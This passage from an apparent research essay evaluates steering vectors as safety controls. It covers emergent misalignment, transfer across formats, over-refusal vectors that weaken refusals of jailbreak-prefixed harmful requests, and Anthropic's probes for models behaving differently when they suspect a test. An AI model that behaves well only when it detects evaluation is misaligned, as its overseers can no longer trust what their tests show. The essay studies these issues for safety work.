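In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea of a common direction. The group that made the topic vectors had reported that a misalignment vector from a medical fine-tune also worked on an extreme-sports fine-tune, where removing the vector's direction cut misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. But both datasets consist of people asking for advice. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between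 those for medical advice and insecure code.

They also removed directions from the model they had trained on bad medical advice. Removing its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the direction from insecure code raised them to 15.28%. This intervention is more direct evidence than cosines, which can mislead, as the format experiments showed. One case in one model is enough to show that the direction does not always transfer, but not how often it fails.

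There is still some evidence for a common mechanism. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) ranked the attention heads in three fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by how far each head moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those from the original model reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. The test used only nine prompts, and all three datasets again consisted of advice. The studies are compatible if models fine-tuned on similar kinds of prompt share a mechanism that models fine-tuned on code have only in part, or not at all.

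### Many behaviours, but not every format

In these experiments, a "general" vector affects many behaviours and domains, but that doesn't make it abstract. Li and colleagues tested the effect of format directly by rewriting bad medical advice as code without changing the content. In a Qwen model, the misalignment directions from the two versions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.46. Converting datasets from advice to code or from code to advice reduced the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also found that the further a prompt's activations were from those of the training data before fine-tuning, the less the model misbehaved on that prompt afterwards, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

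The efficiency result is evidence against the assumption that a vector trained for one narrow behaviour will be strongest if it changes only that behaviour. The general vector did better on the medical data, but it also changed much more of the model's other behaviour. A developer who compared only the medical answers would have chosen the vector with the larger spillover. The result doesn't overturn the trade-off between a strong effect on matched prompts and a consistent effect across formats.

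Testing for transfer might not warn her. Suppose she has two vectors meant to reduce deception and measures how many percentage points each one changes the rates of deceptive answers and refusals. The numbers are invented.

| Vector | Deception, quiz | Deception, email | Refusals, quiz | Refusals, email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | −28 | +25 | +26 |
| B | −30 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Vector A reduces deception almost equally in both formats, so it passes a transfer test that vector B fails. But it affects refusals just as consistently, and she would notice this only if she measured refusals too.

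## Choosing a vector for a safety control

Suppose the developer has ruled out vectors with too much spillover and has two candidates left for reducing deception, one specific and one abstract. The better choice depends on how many of the model's inputs will differ from her quizzes, and on whether she cares about the average effect or the worst case. In the toy model, a specific vector had an effect of 2.24 in its own context and 0.45 in any other, while a perfectly abstract vector of the same length had an effect of 1 in every context.

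### Averages, worst cases and minimum effects

If a share s of the inputs is shifted, the specific vector's average effect is

2.24 (1 − s) + 0.45 s = 2.24 − 1.79 s

This equals 1 when s = 1.24/1.79, or about 69%.

| Share of inputs shifted | Specific, average | Abstract, average | Specific, worst | Abstract, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.24 | 1 | 2.24 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.79 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
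| 50% | 1.34 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |

She should use the specific vector if she wants the best average result, unless more than two thirds of the inputs are unlike her quizzes. But if she cares most about the worst case, she should switch to the abstract vector as soon as any inputs are unlike her quizzes.

A safety control usually needs a large enough effect on each input, because extra honesty in quizzes doesn't make up for deception in emails. The average effect is therefore a poor guide for most safety controls. Suppose the control must reach some minimum effect to change the model's answer.

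| Minimum effect | Specific vector works | Abstract vector works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| 0.8 | Only in quizzes | Everywhere |
| 1.5 | Only in quizzes | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Nowhere | Nowhere |

With 40% of inputs shifted, the specific vector has the higher average effect, 1.52 compared with 1. But the model's answers change only if its preference moves by some minimum amount. If that minimum is 0.8, the specific vector fails on all of the shifted inputs, while the abstract vector fails on none. If it is 1.5, the abstract vector fails on every input, and the specific one still works on 60% of them. The developer therefore has to measure this minimum, at least roughly, before she can choose a vector.

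These scores also assume that behaviour responds fully to the shared part of the concept. If it responds only a fifth as strongly, neither vector scores close to 0.8 outside the quizzes.

### The cost of extra strength

If an effect of 1 is too weak, the developer can raise it to 1.5 by multiplying the abstract vector by 1.5. She would have to multiply the specific vector by 3.35 to get the same effect outside the quizzes, which would raise its effect in quizzes to 7.5. The abstract vector therefore needs a smaller multiplier to reach a minimum effect in every context. In quizzes alone, the specific vector needs the smaller multiplier, since it reaches 1.5 there at two thirds of its original length.

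A vector's length matters because stronger steering damages the rest of the output. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of eight kinds of vector in two Gemma 2 models. A judge model rated how strongly each response expressed a chosen concept and how well it addressed the user's instruction. As strength increased, the instruction score fell steadily for all eight. In earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell, so steering beyond a certain strength there would lower both scores.

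The same strength can also have worse side effects in an unfamiliar context. Yang and colleagues set each method's strength on English prompts and kept it for the other languages. In Gemma-2-2B, a mean-difference vector raised the concept's score by 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and in the other languages. But relevance to the instruction fell by 0.27 in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. A developer who raises the strength to protect shifted inputs may therefore be raising it where the side effects are already worst.

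### Adding the two vectors

She could also combine the two vectors. In the toy model, adding them and scaling the sum back to length 1 gives an effect of 1.90 in quizzes and 0.85 elsewhere. This meets a minimum of 0.8 everywhere and a minimum of 1.5 in quizzes. The combined vector has the highest average effect of the three options when between 45% and 86% of inputs are shifted. If she adjusts the proportions so that the effect elsewhere is exactly 0.8, the effect in quizzes rises to 2.0, the most that any vector of length 1 can achieve there without falling below 0.8 in other contexts.

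Real vectors won't separate so cleanly, and there is limited evidence that adding them together helps. Davidson and colleagues found that the sum of an instruction vector and a demonstration vector often worked better than either one alone, though part of the benefit was just amplification. The most direct test would be to add a function vector to a concept vector, but nobody seems to have done this.

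The evidence is better for adding a vector to a *prompt*. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tested how often four models followed formatting instructions. With only the instruction in the prompt, the models followed it 62% to 86% of the time. Adding a trained steering vector raised that to 83% to 93%, but lowered coherence by up to 6 points on a 100-point scale. This combination might especially suit concept vectors, because they do little on a query that doesn't already contain the task, and a prompt can supply it.

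### A detector and several vectors

Another option is to use the specific vector for quizzes and the abstract vector for everything else, with a detector to tell the two apart. A perfect detector would give an effect of 2.24 in quizzes and 1 elsewhere. If the detector mistakes 10% of the shifted inputs for quizzes, the average effect on shifted inputs only falls from 1 to about 0.94. But if the minimum acceptable effect is 0.8, the control fails on that 10%, while the abstract vector alone would not fail on any shifted inputs.

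Detectors tend to do worse when their target is rare. Wu and colleagues also used their vectors to detect concepts in text. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the mean-difference vector had an F1 score of 0.92 when half of the passages contained the concept, and 0.71 when about 1% did. A developer who tests her detector on equal numbers of quizzes and conversations could therefore overestimate how well it will work in use.

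Different detectors for the same thing can also give different results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes several ways of measuring whether the model suspects that it is being tested, including using contrastive vectors as probes, translating activations into words, and questioning the model afterwards. These three methods all gave higher scores to tests than to real use, and higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, but the correlations between them were small. Results from the probes and the translated activations differed most on tests built from real coding sessions, which the probes could hardly distinguish from real use. A control that relied on the probes to trigger steering would have treated many of those tests as real use.

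A detector can also fail under distribution shift, because its developer trains it on contexts she has thought of and the most important input may come from a different one. A sensible default is to use the abstract vector whenever the detector's confidence is low, so that an unfamiliar input gets the quiz vector only if it closely resembles a quiz.

### Steering only some tokens

Heyman and Vandeputte make the decision at each token instead of once per input. They started from the observation that an instruction in the prompt also changes a model's activations. To measure this change, they ran the same response with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary control vector adds the same amount at every token. Their method learns the amount from the activations:

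h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

The method learns the direction w and the number b along with v. If w · h + b is 2 at one token and −1 at the next, the method adds 2αv at the first and nothing at the second.

To compare methods fairly, the researchers adjusted α until each method's text scored 80 out of 100 for coherence, then measured how strongly the model showed traits such as sycophancy. In three models, a constant vector in one layer scored 72 to 89, while the version with learned amounts scored 83 to 99. The gap was small when they steered every layer. It was also small on AxBench with Gemma-2-9B when they trained the two single-layer versions to imitate the prompt's effect on the activations, with scores of 0.903 and 0.900.

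A condition that works on familiar inputs may not work on new ones. In the cross-language test by Yang and colleagues, the all-layer version of this method kept 92% of its overall improvement. Another adaptive method uses a network to generate the push from the current activations and a description of the concept. It kept only 43%, because it expressed the concept less than half as strongly outside English. The fixed mean-difference vector kept only 46%, mostly because its side effects grew. An adaptive rule can therefore transfer better or slightly worse than a fixed vector, so the developer has to test the rule as well as the direction.

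### Composing vectors for a new task

If the developer has a few examples from the new context, she can mix existing vectors instead of computing a new one. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Adapt*, start with a small set of concept vectors for each domain. For reasoning tasks, these are the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and conscientiousness. An automatic search then looks for the weights αᵢ in

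h′ = h + Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ

With five vectors, the search has five numbers to find, instead of the thousands in a new vector, so a handful of examples can be enough. It maximises

J = Σ_wrong Δp − Σ_right (λ_flip · flip + λ_drop · drop)

The first sum runs over examples that the model originally got wrong, and Δp is the rise in the probability of the correct answer. The second runs over examples it originally got right, where *flip* is 1 if steering makes the answer wrong and *drop* is 1 if steering makes the model less confident. The penalties are much larger than the possible gains, so a mixture that corrects several answers but makes one wrong scores worse than no steering. Such heavy penalties for inputs that steering moves the wrong way make sense for a safety control.

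Han and colleagues tested nine tasks in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The mixtures beat the unsteered model in all 27 combinations of task and model, and the reported average improvement was 8.2%. This is presumably a relative figure, since the gains average about 4.6 percentage points. Nearly a quarter of the total gain comes from one result, where Mistral's refusal score rose from 49.7 to 79.2. A rival method did better than the mixtures in 9 of the 27 combinations. For refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, putting examples in the prompt worked better.

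Ordinary contrastive vectors were riskier than the mixtures. For refusal in Qwen 2.5 7B, contrastive activation addition lowered the score from 80.5 to 61.3, while the mixture raised it to 88.5. But the mixtures had the advantage of labelled examples from the task itself, so the method offers little protection until a developer has noticed a shift and can adapt to it.

### Over-refusal and the safety of shifted inputs

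For a safety control, a developer needs the vector to keep its intended effect when the inputs change, and the model to keep its other safe behaviours. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested both with vectors meant to reduce over-refusal. A model over-refuses when it rejects a harmless request, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it sounds dangerous.

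They wanted the model to answer such requests while still refusing harmful ones. When they computed the vectors, they included refusals of harmful requests among the examples of desired behaviour, and they chose the strength that best separated the two kinds of request. Besides the intended effect, they then measured the model's general abilities, its refusal of familiar harmful requests, and its refusal of harmful requests made to look different by adding a prefix designed to get past refusals.

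The table shows their results before and after steering with the mean-difference vector. Compliance is the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered. Safety is a classifier's score for the answers to harmful requests, where 100 is safest.

| Model | Compliance, familiar requests | Compliance, new requests | Safety, plain requests | Safety, prefixed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 43 → 58 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
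| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 52 → 86 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 64 → 95 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 35 → 54 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The vector reduced over-refusal on both familiar and new requests, so it would pass an ordinary transfer test. It had little effect on safety for plain harmful requests, except in the smaller Llama model, but lowered safety by 15 to 28 points on prefixed harmful requests. Knowledge and mathematics scores were mostly unchanged. The main exception was a vector trained directly on the desired answers, which cut Qwen's score on a general-knowledge benchmark from 62% to 33%.

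Goyal and Daumé explain the result by plotting the activations. Prefixed harmful requests lie much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones do, so a push towards answering harmless requests also affects the prefixed harmful ones.

An abstract vector might not solve this problem. Suppose a model's score for refusing exceeds its score for answering by 5 on plain harmful requests and by 1 on prefixed ones. A vector that lowers this margin by 2 in every context leaves the model refusing the plain requests (5 − 2 = 3) but answering the prefixed ones (1 − 2 = −1). The vector has the same effect in both contexts, but the outcomes differ because the margin was smaller for prefixed requests to begin with. The toy scores don't show this because they use the same minimum effect for every input.

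One of the other methods projects the vector for true refusals out of the vector for false refusals. In all four models, it lost less safety on prefixed requests than the mean-difference vector did, but it still lost 9 to 25 points. A developer with a vector against deception therefore has to check refusals in emails as well as in quizzes.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as rivals

She should also ask whether she needs a vector at all. AxBench was the first large comparison with the obvious alternatives. Its 500 concepts come from automatically labelled features of Gemma 2 models, and each method has to make the model express a concept while it answers ordinary instructions. A judge model gives scores from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the overall score is their harmonic mean:

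3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a 0 on any of the three makes it 0. Expressing the concept more strongly therefore can't make up for broken text. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two models.

| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
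| ReFT-r1 (a trained vector) | 0.543 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| Linear probe used as a vector | 0.098 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, each of which can serve as a vector. The linear probe was one of the best methods for detecting the concepts but one of the worst for steering towards them, which is more evidence that a direction can represent a concept well without being good for controlling it.

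The gap has since narrowed. In May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte reported that their all-layer method scored 1.120 in Gemma-2-9B, against 1.075 for prompting. In the 2B model, it scored 0.871, against 0.731 for prompting. The same month, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argued that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines after all, if each feature gets its own strength, chosen from twenty values. In November, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reported 0.867 for a learned shift of the activations in Gemma-2-2B and 0.914 for LoRA. LoRA had scored only about 0.64 on that model in the original comparison, so training and tuning can matter as much as the type of method.

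Trained vectors now match or beat prompting on AxBench, but simple mean differences are still far behind. A higher AxBench score is not enough reason to choose a vector over prompting, however. Yang and colleagues found that every activation-steering method that expressed a concept more strongly than their prompting baseline also caused larger side effects. On English prompts in Gemma-2-2B, the all-layer method raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.96 and 0.11 for prompting.

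AxBench is also an indirect test for a safety control. Goyal and Daumé point out that it gives a model a higher score for bringing in a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, even when it has nothing to do with the question. A developer who wants less deception needs a change that appears only where it is relevant. Still, a well-written prompt takes little effort to try, and a vector that neither outperforms the prompt nor improves results when combined with it isn't worth the side effects.

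### Steering at AI laboratories

Laboratories steer their largest models, at least during evaluation. To find out whether Mythos 5 behaves well partly because it treats its situation as a possible test, Anthropic subtracted three vectors related to being tested while running the model through 200 test scenarios. One vector came from a single pair of sentences, one about an AI in a simulated test and the other about an AI in a conversation. The second came from a larger set of prompts about whether anyone monitors the model's outputs, and the third from a larger set about models that behave differently when observed.

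The researchers took two precautions that any developer could copy. They set the steering strength at 1% of the average size of the activations in the model's middle layer, which was low enough to cause almost no loss of quality. For comparison, they also steered with five control vectors from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Subtracting the vector for behaving differently when observed made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. Some of the control vectors changed misbehaviour by a similar amount, so the drop in mentions of testing is easier to attribute to the vector's meaning than the rise in misbehaviour is. The other two vectors of interest had smaller and less consistent effects. Anthropic also warns that the test-versus-conversation vector may simply make the model friendlier.

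Steering is easier in evaluation than in deployment because researchers know the inputs, can compare several vectors and can throw out a result that looks wrong. If a vector fails in evaluation, they get a misleading measurement, whereas in deployment a user gets an unsafe answer.

In June 2026, Anthropic briefly planned to use steering in a deployed model as well. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the first version of the system card, which listed steering vectors and prompt modification among the methods for making Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier AI models. Anthropic would not have told users. After strong criticism, it withdrew the plan within 48 hours. When a classifier detects a request for help with frontier AI development, the apps now pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user.

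The safeguard would have affected about 0.03% of queries, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a longer version of the post on LessWrong. The post argues that the secrecy did more harm than the steering, since anyone who got an odd answer about machine learning could suspect interference. A switch to another model is easy to announce, but a steered answer looks like any other. The system card listed possible methods but gave no results for them, so the episode doesn't show whether steering would have worked.

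There is little public evidence about steering in other laboratories' deployed models. The evidence for using an abstract vector as a safety control still comes mainly from word tasks.

### Testing a vector before use

A developer can settle most of these questions for her own model with a test that imitates deployment.

1. Write down the failure to prevent, the minimum effect that would prevent it, and the largest acceptable side effects.
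2. Sort the prompts by context, such as quizzes, emails and long conversations, and set some *whole* contexts aside.
3. Use the remaining contexts to compute the vectors and choose the layer. Adjust each vector's strength until all the candidates have the same side effects.
4. Fix every setting, then run the candidates on the contexts set aside. Include the unsteered model, a good prompt and a few unrelated vectors for comparison.
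5. For each context, report the effect, the share of inputs that moved the wrong way, and the side effects. Judge each vector by its worst context.

Holding out random prompts instead of whole contexts would make every test prompt resemble something in the training set. The rule about fixed settings resembles the protocol of *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), which tests steering methods in a single deployment configuration without retuning them for each scenario. Vectors are compared at equal side effects because otherwise one can score better just by being applied more strongly. Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison at equal coherence is a good model, although coherence alone wouldn't reveal a rise in refusals.

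The results might look like this, with invented numbers for two vectors at equal side effects.

| Held-out context | Specific, effect | Specific, wrong way | Abstract, effect | Abstract, wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1.3 | 12% | 0.9 | 6% |
| Summaries | 1.1 | 15% | 0.9 | 7% |
| Conversations in French | 0.3 | 38% | 0.8 | 9% |

The specific vector has a slightly higher average than the abstract vector, 0.90 compared with 0.87. But if the minimum for each context is 0.8, the specific vector fails in French, where it also moves more than a third of the inputs the wrong way. The abstract vector passes in all three contexts, though it moves 9% of inputs the wrong way, which a developer may still find too many.

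The number of contexts limits what such a test can show. If a vector passes in all ten held-out contexts, it could still fail in as many as 26% of all contexts, at 95% confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Even this bound assumes that the ten are a random sample of the contexts in which the model will be used. Adding thousands of prompts from the same ten contexts doesn't lower it.

The contexts also have to resemble the failure that the control is meant to prevent. Researchers test translations and rewordings most often because they are easy to produce. But the over-refusal vectors passed a test on new harmless requests and failed on harmful requests with a prefix. Similarly, a vector against deception may work in five languages and still fail when the model can finish a task only by hiding a mistake. At least some of the held-out contexts for that vector should therefore give the model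 a reason to deceive.

Such contexts are hard to make realistic. Anthropic found that the more suspicious a scenario was, the more signs the model showed of suspecting a test. The company could not tell whether this also happens in real high-stakes use, because it had no reliable source of comparable transcripts. When a vector passes in these scenarios, the model may have been behaving better than usual because it suspected a test.

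If a vector reaches the minimum in every held-out context with acceptable side effects, the developer can use it, whether it is specific or abstract. If it passes in only some contexts, she can use it only in those and send other inputs to a different safeguard, as Anthropic does when it passes requests to an older model. If no vector passes, a prompt or fine-tuning is a better choice, and she should test it in the same way.
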